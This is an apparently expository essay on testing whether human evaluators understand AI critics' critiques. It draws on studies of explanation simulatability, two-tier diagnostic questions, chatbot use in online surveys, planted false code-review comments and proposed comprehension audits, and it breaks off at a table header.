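People who can predict a system's output may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions, but some also saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated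 the price themselves.

People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely than other participants did, even though the model was more accurate than they were. Two of the apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. In the first experiment, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct this mistake than people who didn't.

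The formula probably distracted people from the apartment. When the researchers pointed out in a later experiment that these apartments were unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model.

An evaluator may likewise learn to predict the critic's next objection without knowing whether it is right. Evaluators should therefore be asked to predict what will happen to the work's results, not what the critic will do.

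### Explanations in words

AI critics explain themselves in sentences, which are easier to read than formulas but don't always match what the model does. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked people to infer from a language model's explanation how it would answer related questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't hard to find there.

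On yes/no questions that the explanation seemed to settle, people's inferences matched the model's answers about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When an inference failed, as with the pork belly, the reader had often understood the explanation, but the model had not followed it. Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible they found the explanations. These ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (0.01 to 0.02).

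Many researchers now use language models in place of human participants, who are expensive. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to altered versions of questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

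Hong and Roth say the explanations consistently helped people. That seems too generous, since there were only 100 questions of each of the seven kinds, so a gain of two points could be due to chance. People did best on questions that changed the original only slightly, such as "some birds" for "all birds" (82% without an explanation and 84% with one). They did worst when the new question reversed an assumption behind the original, getting 36% right without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than guessing.

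Some explanations were persuasive but weren't relevant to the new question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth found cases like this in which people dropped a correct prediction after reading the explanation.

A newer experiment with language models as the predictors suggests that this risk may be greater for skilled readers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the explanations that models gave after training helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones. The trained models described confidently and in detail what would change their behaviour, but were often wrong. If people react similarly, a confident, wrong critique would hurt the predictions of an expert who could have predicted the result alone more than those of a novice.

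### Does a good prediction mean a good decision?

For oversight, predictions matter only if they are informative about verdicts. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions and verdicts directly. Participants saw photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

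In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, other people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
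| Explanation that most people preferred when predicting | Yes | No |
| Explanation that most people preferred when deciding | No | Yes |

Someone who relied on the prediction task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally good. But people caught many more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients. Ratings were misleading too, because the people who made real decisions preferred and trusted the list.

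The experiment suggests that an explanation's effect on predictions can be a poor guide to its effect on decisions, at least in a test with plates of food and a simulated AI. It doesn't show that someone who predicts well will decide badly, because it compared kinds of explanation and different people did the two tasks.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. People who had explanations made 74% of decisions correctly, about as many as if they had always agreed with the AI. In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and their preferences looked more like those from the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

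A correct prediction is evidence that an evaluator can work out what a critique implies when asked, but weaker evidence that they did so before giving a verdict. For example, an evaluator might correctly predict that a method's advantage will vanish on new data, yet have approved the method an hour earlier because the report looked thorough. It would help to ask for the prediction before the verdict and then compare the two. An evaluator who expects no advantage on new data but still calls the method an improvement has not applied their understanding to the verdict.

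### Four predictions about the best of 20 runs

A grader could ask evaluators to predict the average gap between the two methods in these four situations. The evaluators should assume, as in the first section, that every run of either method has the same true accuracy and that scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| What happens next | Average gap to expect | Could someone answer by rote? |
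| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone scores the reported model and the baseline on new test data | None | Yes |
| The team also runs the baseline 20 times and compares the best run of each method | None | Yes |
| The team repeats the original comparison with 5 runs of its method instead of 20 | About 1.16 points | No |
| The team repeats the original comparison with 20 new runs of its method | About 1.87 points | No |

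Alice can answer the first two questions from memory. She knows that the team cherry-picked, so she assumes that the gap isn't real and will go away, and treating both methods alike sounds fair to her. She could also reason that equally good methods can't have a gap. Each of these shortcuts leads her to answer "none", which is right for the first two situations but wrong for the last two.

Follow-up questions make the first two harder to answer by rote. After the first question, the grader could ask which of the two scores will change. The new method's score should fall by about 1.87 points, because its luck was specific to the old test set, while the baseline's score should stay the same on average. After the second question, the grader could ask whether the two reported scores are now accurate. Alice may say yes, which would be wrong because both scores are about 1.87 points too high.

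A good answer to the third question is that the gap shrinks but more than half of it remains, because the first few runs raise the best score much more than later ones do. Evaluators don't need to know the exact figure, but someone who assumes that a quarter of the runs must produce a quarter of the gap will say about 0.5 points. The fourth question tests for the mistake Alice made in the first section, when she took a second flawed comparison for a successful replication.

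A single test on real data is a weak check of these predictions, because its outcome also depends on luck. In the first situation, the gap on new data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Nearly half of such tests would show a gap of more than 1 point in either direction, even though "none" is the right prediction. A grader who ran one test and marked Bob wrong would make much the same mistake as the one the critique describes.

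Repeating the experiment many times would solve this, but it can take a lot of resources. For the third question, if the log contains all 20 scores, the grader can instead draw five of them at random, note the highest, and repeat this many times. On average, the highest of five should be about 0.7 points below the highest of all 20.

### Flaws without predictions, and right predictions for the wrong reason

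Some flaws don't affect a paper's results, so predicting results can't test whether an evaluator understood them. Suppose a critic objects that a paper doesn't cite earlier work with the same idea. Adding the citation would not change any of the results. Similarly, a classifier trained on medical records without permission would be just as accurate if the researchers had gotten permission. An evaluator could predict how a reviewer or an ethics board would react, but that mostly tests what they know about reviewers and ethics boards. Questions about new cases work better, for example whether the missing citation would matter if the other work had come out a month after the paper.

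Other flaws do have consequences, but these appear too late to check an evaluator's prediction. A critic may object that a safety test would miss a failure that happens once in a million uses. The evaluator can predict that the failure will eventually occur, but the organisation may wait years to find out whether it does.

A correct prediction can also come from a wrong idea of the flaw. Suppose an evaluator believes that the system learned the answers to the test questions over its 20 attempts. Test answers do leak into training in some AI work, but the critique describes a different flaw. This evaluator will correctly predict that the gap vanishes on new data, and may also predict that it shrinks with five runs.

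To find this misunderstanding, the grader could ask how large the gap would be if the team had picked one of the 20 runs at random and reported its score on the original test set. The average gap would be zero, because the luck comes only from choosing the highest score. Someone who thinks the system learned the test would expect the gap to remain.

People may also predict correctly without using the critique. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found this with language models that predicted a classifier's outputs. The classifier was wrong in half of the cases, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, models that saw only the task description and category names scored above 70%, which required making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little to their scores.

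An experienced evaluator could similarly know that reported improvements often shrink on new data and predict this after every critique, whether or not the critique is right. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-step design that addresses this, and Hase and Bansal's experiment used the same idea. The person predicts first without the explanation and then with it, and only the difference counts as the explanation's effect. If the first prediction was already right, the evaluator may have relied on habit or found the flaw without the critic's help, so the grader still has to ask for the reason for the prediction.

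## How should an understanding check be scored, and how can it be passed without understanding?

An evaluator who expects every reported gain to shrink on new data will get many prediction tasks right without understanding the critique, which is a false pass. A false failure happens when someone who understood the critique does badly on the check, perhaps because they misread a question. Medical tests produce the same two errors, and the simple arithmetic doctors use to work out how much to trust a result also works for understanding checks. The evidence on how people pass these checks without understanding comes from physics students, medical courses and online surveys, since nobody seems to have studied it with critiques of AI work.

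### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that 40 of every 100 evaluators understand the critique of the classifier. The check has four questions with four options each, and three right answers are enough to pass. Evaluators who understand the critique get each question right 90% of the time, so they have a 65.6% chance of getting all four right (0.9⁴) and a 29.2% chance of getting exactly three right (4 × 0.9³ × 0.1). In total, 94.8% of them pass.

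Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of getting each question right and, by the same calculation, a 5.1% chance of passing. Of the 100 evaluators, about 38 pass because they understood and 3 by luck, so someone who passes has a 93% chance of having understood.

But few evaluators will guess blindly after reading a critique. Alice remembers what it said, and some questions repeat its wording closely enough for her to recognise the answer. If people who don't understand the critique get each question right 60% of the time, 47.5% of them pass. That adds about 29 false passes to the 38 deserved ones. Someone who passes now has only a 57% chance of understanding the critique, compared with 40% before the check, so the organisation has learned little.

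A failure is still informative. In the second case, 94% of those who fail did not understand the critique, almost the same as the 96% in the first. An organisation can therefore rely on this check to find people who need help, but not to certify the rest. (Both results also depend on how many people understand to begin with. If only 10 in 100 did, a pass in the second case would mean an 18% chance of understanding.)

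There are several ways to improve the check. The table assumes again that 40% of evaluators understand.

| Change to the check | Pass rate of those who understand | Pass rate of those who don't | Chance that someone who passes understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.8% | 47.5% | 57% |
| Eight questions, six right answers to pass | 96.2% | 31.5% | 67% |
| Four right answers to pass | 65.6% | 13.0% | 77% |
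| Questions that memory answers 40% of the time instead of 60% | 94.8% | 17.9% | 78% |
| Two of the four questions ask about look-alikes, which people without understanding get right 10% of the time | 94.8% | 7.3% | 90% |

Doubling the number of questions reduces false passes less than one might expect, because people can answer some of the extra questions from memory too. Raising the pass mark reduces them more, but it fails a third of the people who understood. Better questions reduce false passes without failing more of the people who understood. Look-alike questions work best because remembering the critique points people toward the wrong answer.

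The table treats each answer as independent. But someone who remembers one part of a critique well probably remembers the rest, so extra questions of the same kind would help even less than the table shows.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The 60% is an assumption, but physics teachers have measured false passes on real questions. The Force Concept Inventory is a test of Newtonian mechanics with 30 five-option questions. In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) gave it to 1,145 Japanese university students, with sub-questions added for four of the 30 questions. Each sub-question tested one of the ideas needed to answer the main question. The researchers counted a student as a false positive if they got the main question right but at least one of its sub-questions wrong.

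Among students who scored 15 out of 30, 57%, 62% and 55% were false positives on three of the four questions. One of these questions is about a car that pushes a truck at constant speed. The car and the truck push on each other equally hard, because every force comes with an equal force in the opposite direction. Some students choose this answer for the wrong reason, thinking the forces must balance because nothing is speeding up. That reasoning would give the wrong answer if the car were accelerating, since the two forces would still be equal.

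The fourth question had only 11% false positives. This difference was expected, because Yasuda and colleagues chose the other three after students in earlier interviews had given wrong reasons for right answers to them. Anyone who writes questions for evaluators can find such weak questions by asking a few people who answered correctly how they got there. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the method counts a careless mistake on one sub-question as a lack of understanding. False failures on the inventory seem to be rarer, and its developers put them at under 10%.

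### Asking for the reason as well as the answer

Interviewing every student takes time, so science teachers often use two-tier questions. The first tier asks for an answer, and the second asks for the reason. In *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, Treagust gives an example for chemistry students. The first tier asks whether the compound of magnesium and oxygen can line the walls of furnaces. The second offers four reasons, including strong covalent bonds and strong ionic forces. Many students can guess that the compound can be used this way, but they get credit only if they also choose ionic forces as the reason.

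The wrong reasons have to be ones that people actually believe. Treagust collects them from interviews, from students' written explanations and from earlier research. A two-tier question about the best of 20 runs could use misunderstandings from earlier sections:

*A team runs its new method and the baseline 20 times each. It reports the best score of the new method and the average score of the baseline. Is the reported gap likely to be too large?*

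*Yes or no, because:*

- *running a method 20 times gives it more training than running it once;*
- *the average hides the baseline's best runs, so the baseline looks worse than it is;*
- *the luckiest of 20 runs scores higher than the method usually would;*
- *after 20 attempts, the system has learned the answers to the test.*

Alice will say yes, since the team picked its best run. She may then choose the second reason, which also mentions picking the best. But the baseline's average is a fair estimate of what it can do, and the problem is the number from the team's best run.

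Suppose each question in the four-question check also asks the person to choose one of four reasons. Someone who remembers 60% of the answers but has to guess the reasons will get both parts right on 15% of questions and pass the check about 1% of the time. If they also remember 60% of the reasons, as they might when the critique explains them, they will pass 14% of the time, and someone who passes has an 80% chance of having understood. Asking for reasons also makes more people who understand fail. If they also choose the right reason 90% of the time, 17% of them fail, compared with 5% without the reasons.

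The second tier, which asks for the reason behind an answer, isn't always the harder one. Fulmer, Chu and colleagues (2015), in *Is it harder to know or to reason?*, analysed two-tier tests taken by 2,382 secondary school students in Korea and Singapore and 582 American undergraduates. Reasons were harder than answers on the first test, on optics, but not consistently harder on the second, on scientific reasoning. Whoever writes a check should therefore try it on people known to understand the flaw and on people who haven't read the critique. If the second group does well on the reasons, the options probably give the answer away.

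A two-tier question also can't distinguish a guess from a firmly held wrong idea. The questions in *Development and Validation of Pharmacology Concept Inventory for Concept‐Based Learning* (2026) address this by offering an "unsure" option and having students write their reason instead of choosing it from a list. Other tests add a third tier that measures confidence. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, students also rated how sure they were, from a complete guess to almost certain. NAAEE's *New Diagnostic Test Measures Misconceptions* describes a test of trainee teachers in which 40% seemed to have a particular misconception based on their answers and reasons, but only 18% did when researchers also used the third tier.

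Someone who guessed wrong still didn't understand, so the third tier should not change their score. It does help decide what to do next, because a guesser needs the explanation again, while a person with a wrong idea needs to hear why it is wrong. But the third tier again relies on people's reports of their own confidence, and people who misunderstand are often sure of themselves.

### Looking up, cramming and leaked questions

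An evaluator who can still see the critique doesn't even need to remember it to answer questions about it, so researchers can take it away before the check. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people studied explanations of an AI system's output for two applicants, and some also had a chatbot that answered their questions. They then answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. This design prevents people from looking up the answers, but it can't show how much difference that makes. If Griffin and colleagues' results carry over, preventing lookup makes little difference when all the questions require inference.

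Taking the critique away doesn't help much if people know when the check is coming, because they can read a good explanation ten minutes earlier and repeat it. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) describe an AI examiner designed to prevent this. It questioned 247 students in a university operating systems course about programs they had submitted. They argue that a question tests only recall if students can answer it from general theory, the assignment, or an explanation they read shortly before the exam. The examiner therefore asked about specific lines of each student's own code and adjusted the difficulty after each answer. The design is reasonable, but the study had no comparison group that crammed.

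A delay between the critique and the check might also help, if memory of something as short as a critique fades in that time. But the delay also gives people more time to prepare, so it works best if they don't know which critiques the check will cover. They can still be told that there will be checks, because people who expect to explain a text seem to understand it somewhat better.

Repeated questions cause a similar problem, because people remember them or pass them on. In *Theoretical and practical training improves knowledge of the examination guidelines*, doctors and others who attended a course on examining spinal cord injuries answered five questions before and after it. Their average on those questions rose from 66% to 89%, but they averaged 36% on four questions that appeared only in the second test.

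Memory does not explain the whole 53-point gap. People had already scored 66% on the repeated questions before the course, so those questions were evidently easier than the new ones. We can't tell how much of the rise from 66% to 89% came from the course and how much from having seen the questions. The course organisers could have found out by randomly splitting the group in half, giving each half a different set of questions before the course, and swapping the sets afterwards.

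The same method works for evaluators. An organisation can write a large pool of questions, give each person a random selection, and add new ones regularly. If people do much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

### Asking a chatbot

People can still give a new question to a chatbot. The best evidence on how often they do this comes from online surveys, and the estimates vary widely.

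Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged participants as suspected of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using one. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants from the recruitment site Prolific and 84% of the 49 from another, Amazon Mechanical Turk. They collected the data in July and August 2025, before AI agents that can fill in a survey by themselves were widely available.

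Other estimates also differ a lot:

- In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. This probably overstates the use of chatbots, since people copy text for other reasons too.
- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool.
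- In a survey of Prolific users described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two thirds said they had never used a language model to answer open questions. A quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often.

People can't be relied on to admit using a language model. None of the participants Xu and Malkin recruited on Prolific reported doing so, including those the researchers had flagged.

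Three current chatbots all answered Xu and Malkin's comprehension check correctly, but only 67% of the people suspected of using a chatbot did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. An evaluator who cared about passing would presumably use the chatbot for both.

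Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk used a language model even with copy and paste blocked, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Looking for people who finished quickly would not have caught the language model users, since suspected users took longer if anything. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI may have helped. None of the 50 people who were asked seemed to use it, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

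Evaluators may be more honest than anonymous survey takers paid $1.25, but they also work with AI all day and may find it easy to ask the critic for answers. If they do, passing the check shows only that the critic agrees with itself. When the result matters, the safest arrangement is probably to have evaluators take the check in a recorded room, as Sarne and colleagues had students do for an exam. A live conversation would also make outside help harder to use. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) proposes attaching a short pass/fail conversation to every written assignment, costing about $1 for ten minutes.

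### Answers that sound good

Chatbots also write the kind of answer that graders like. Two raters who scored the written answers in the drone survey, but not for understanding, rated those of suspected language model users as more polished and more detailed. These answers were longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12 on a question about handling data, and mentioned four themes instead of one. A grader who goes by overall impression would therefore give them higher marks, and so might one who counts ideas. A rubric helps only if it gives points for things that matter to the flaw, such as how large it is.

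Graders may also mark an evaluator's explanation generously because the verdict was right. Sarne and colleagues had one AI model grade the student's code without seeing the exam, and another grade the exam without direct access to the code. An organisation could likewise hide the evaluator's verdict from whoever grades the explanation.

Surprise follow-up questions are harder to prepare for. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends asking students in oral exams what breaks if a condition of a definition is removed, or giving them a failed argument to diagnose and repair. It doesn't test either recommendation.

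A failed argument about the classifier might run: "Luck adds 1.87 points to the best of 20 runs and the reported gap is 1.9 points, so the new method is better by 0.03 points." Alice may find this convincing, since it uses the right numbers. Bob should notice that 1.87 is only an average. In any one comparison, the gap due to luck varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, mostly because of the single baseline run. The new method could easily be a point better or worse than the baseline. To repair the argument, Bob would ask for the average of several runs of each method.

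### Passing by agreeing

If every critique in a check is correct, an evaluator can do well by accepting all of them. Planting false critiques helps detect this strategy, but overall accuracy can still hide it. If 80% of the critiques are correct and 20% are false, someone who accepts everything gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Someone who accepts 85% of the correct critiques and 25% of the false ones is right 83% of the time. Their accuracy is almost the same, even though the second evaluator rejects most of the false critiques and the first rejects none.

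A better score is the share of correct critiques a person accepts minus the share of false critiques they accept. The first evaluator gets 100% − 100% = 0, and the second gets 85% − 25% = 60 points. Someone who rejects everything also gets 0.

Writing false critiques that sound plausible takes effort, but one ready-made collection exists for code. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CRJudgeBench*, collected 1,199 comments that people had written while reviewing changes to popular Python projects. Experts confirmed that 764 were technically correct and 435 were not. Only 65 of the incorrect ones were genuine mistakes by reviewers. The researchers made the other 370 by altering correct comments in one of three ways:

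- They reversed the meaning of 130 comments, for example by turning "These imports are not used" into "These imports are used".
- In 88, they replaced the name of a function or another piece of code with a different name.
- They attached 152 to the wrong part of the code.

AI models did badly at telling correct comments from incorrect ones. On a test set of 359 comments, six general-purpose models caught between 2% and 21% of the incorrect ones, while accepting at least 88% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each accepted about 95% of all comments, although only 64% were correct. A model that Pan and colleagues trained for this task caught 38% of the incorrect ones. An evaluator who forwards an incorrect comment to a chatbot may therefore get the wrong answer, so planted critiques can also help detect evaluators who rely on chatbots, at least until models improve.

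Pan and colleagues tested no people, and we don't know how well evaluators would do. In a separate study they cite, developers rejected 56% of about 31,000 comments from an AI code reviewer, often because the comments were false alarms. But those developers knew their own code, and some of the rejected comments were out of scope or redundant, not wrong.

The collection has limits as a test of understanding. Anyone who looks at the code can see that a comment is attached to the wrong lines without following the comment's reasoning. Evaluators may also notice the odd tone of "These imports are used", which isn't a complaint. The 65 genuine mistakes are probably the best test material. The collection is public, so evaluators could also look up the answers.

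To test understanding, a false critique should state the facts correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose a system ran its own method once and the baseline 20 times, and reported the baseline's best score. The critic objects that this cherry-picking exaggerates the method's advantage. An evaluator can confirm in the log that the critic describes the runs correctly. But reporting the best of 20 runs favours the baseline, so the comparison makes the new method look about 1.87 points worse than it is. An evaluator who only recognises the cherry-picking will accept the critique, whereas one who works out which method it favours will reject it.

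### Testing the check itself

None of these remedies shows that a check measures understanding. To find out, researchers could run an experiment in four steps:

1. Evaluators review several pieces of AI work without help, which measures their prior skill.
2. They review further pieces, each with one critique. Chance decides whether the critique is valid or invalid. They give a verdict on each and rate their confidence in it.
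3. After each verdict, a randomly chosen half of the evaluators take the understanding check. The other half spend the same time rereading the critique.
4. Some days later, everyone reviews new work without a critic. Some pieces contain flaws that the valid critiques had described, in a different setting, and others contain look-alikes.

In the group that took the check, the researchers would then test whether its score predicts correct verdicts in the last step. They could fit a model such as

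log odds of a correct verdict = a + b × prior skill + c × confidence + d × check score.

The check is valid if *d* is clearly positive. Between two evaluators with the same prior skill and confidence, the one who scored higher on the check would then be more likely to judge new work correctly.

If the analysis doesn't account for prior skill, a check that measures only general ability would look valid. Students' scores from an AI examiner built by Sarne and colleagues had no clear relationship with the quality of the code they had submitted (a correlation of −0.07), but did correlate with their overall grades (0.42). The exam may have detected who understood their own program, which better students did more often, or it may have detected only who was good at exams. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the AI examiner's scores with those of human examiners.

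The model should include evaluators' own confidence, because if confidence predicted their verdicts as well as the check did, the check would be unnecessary.

Invalid critiques help distinguish understanding from agreement. If high scorers on the check accept valid critiques more often than low scorers but don't reject invalid ones more often, the check rewards agreeing with the critic. This could easily happen, because someone can explain a critique accurately without noticing that it misreports the work.

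The group without a check is included for a different reason, to show whether taking the check teaches people anything. The check could make evaluators better at reviewing new work even if its scores predict nothing. In that case, organisations should use it for training and ignore the scores.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.24 between check scores and later verdicts, after allowing for skill and confidence, researchers would need about 135 people in the group that takes the check and the same number in the other group. By comparison, Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, and Wen and colleagues had 32 participants. The last step would also need supervision, to make sure participants work without a chatbot's help.

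Even a good check might look weaker than it is in this experiment, because people can understand an idea and still not think of it in a new setting. The researchers could ask about each new piece of work first without a hint and then with one, as was done with the story about the general and the fortress.

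## How could understanding checks be built into the oversight of AI systems?

Even an accurate check of understanding is useless if nobody acts on the result. Many "human in the loop" systems only ask a person to approve or reject what an AI did. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that someone can do this without understanding the work at all.

### How people review AI-written code

Programmers already judge AI work every day. Three 2026 studies of how they do this rely on self-reports.

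Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents to write code. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that reading line by line can't keep up with the agents. The sample was not representative, but the first figure is probably too low in one respect because it leaves out developers who wrongly believe they understood the code.

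Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading files, without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not significant.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them to approve a change. For code written by people, the most common answer was that tests cover the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written code, 55% said they must be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for human code. They were also more likely to say they would block an AI-written change if part of it remained uncertain (44%, compared with 19% for human code).

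Holding AI work to the standard of reviewers' own understanding is less reassuring than it sounds, because each reviewer decides whether they understand the work, and people are poor at judging this.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted researchers' descriptions of how they check AI-written code. About 53% ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, 19% read it, and 2% asked a colleague or supervisor. The code in the classifier example would pass the most common check, since a program that trains a model 20 times and reports the best score can run without errors.

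*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Amazon required two people to review changes to around 335 critical systems during a 90-day "reset". The Linux kernel project lets AI tools contribute code but doesn't let them sign it off. Both rules make people responsible for the code, but neither tests what they understood.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts test how well the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it, including the parts that AI agents did for them. The piece could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. Even if it consists of hundreds of agent runs, whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

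An audit has four steps:

1. The auditors pick a piece of work, either at random or because of warning signs, and study its code, logs and documents without telling the team.
2. They call in the people responsible at short notice, which leaves little time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they ask what the team did, why, and how it could fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers.
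4. They write a report with a grade, which the team can appeal.

Only understanding that the team had when it accepted the work counts, so people must say if they learned something afterwards. The required depth depends on the topic:

| Required depth | Topics |
| --- | --- |
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
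| Limited | The inner workings of the AI model and the causes of its behaviour, where nobody has to know more than the field does |

Someone in the room must be able to answer each question, but it doesn't have to be the same person each time. The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas, or gaps that arose because someone left, and it comes with a deadline for closing them. A single serious gap in an important area means a fail.

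If a team fails a check, it stops developing the work, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even internally, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs would have a reason to hide what they don't know.

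Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they drafted with an AI model. In the first, a program tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team lead describes the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the lead says the program leaves it out. A colleague checks the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so such a run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

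In the second case, an engineer saw a six-point swing on one benchmark, reran the tests with a new random seed, and reported only the second run. When questioned, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, because an audit fails people for not knowing what they did, not for errors of scientific judgement like this one. Bodkin and colleagues say the engineer understands the error when questioned, but the dialogue hardly shows that.

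Choosing between two runs after seeing their scores is a smaller version of reporting the best of 20. A team that reported its best run could probably pass an audit too, if it knew exactly what it had done and could discuss the problem once the auditors raised it. An audit therefore doesn't test whether anyone would have recognised the flaw without being prompted.

The proposal builds on *Position* by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), who argue that people's results with AI can improve while their ability to explain, verify or intervene declines. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding people must keep to oversee AI systems they hand work to. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the paper recommends regular checks without AI help and corrective action by the institution, but doesn't specify how an AI company should do this.

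### Signs of declining attention

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that develop AI to see whether human review is keeping up. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes.

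If code output nearly triples and people write as many comments as before, comments per line fall to about 35% of their earlier level. The drop is therefore roughly what we would expect if reviewers paid the same total attention to much more code, and it doesn't show that they understood less of what they read. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as hints about where to audit, and public code may not reflect what happens inside the leading companies.

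No leading AI company has tried comprehension audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' access, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot of at least 22 audits, without binding consequences. They admit that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. The auditors could partly solve this by also examining some people on another team's work, because if those people passed too, the audits would be too easy.

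### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a share f of a company's work would fail an audit. If auditors choose at random, each audit has a 1 − f chance of finding nothing wrong, and n audits in a row find nothing with a chance of (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance p of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for the number of audits gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f).

For a 99% chance of catching a failure when a quarter of the work would fail, n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01, which rounds up to 17. The other figures Bodkin and colleagues give follow in the same way:

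| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of catching one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose at random, that failures are independent, and that audits are always accurate. The last assumption matters most. If auditors notice only half of the teams that don't understand their work, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17.

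Audits can also fail people who do understand. If this happens to 5% of them, 17 audits at a company with no problem have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure is therefore a good reason to look more closely but weak evidence that a company is losing track of its research. Since every failure also pauses work, false ones would cause needless delays.

### Licences, audits and checks

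Regulators already examine people who run dangerous machines. Bodkin and colleagues compare their audit reports to the standards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to examine reactor operators and the Federal Aviation Administration uses to examine pilots. But they point out that engineers understand the principles behind reactors and aircraft, while nobody fully understands why AI models behave as they do.

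The closest equivalent of a licensing exam for evaluators would be a test on work with planted flaws, which they would have to pass before judging real work. Because the flaws are planted, the examiner would know the right answers in advance. But passing the test wouldn't show whether an evaluator understood a particular critique they read later.

| | Licensing examination | Comprehension audit | Check on one critique |
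| --- | --- | --- | --- |
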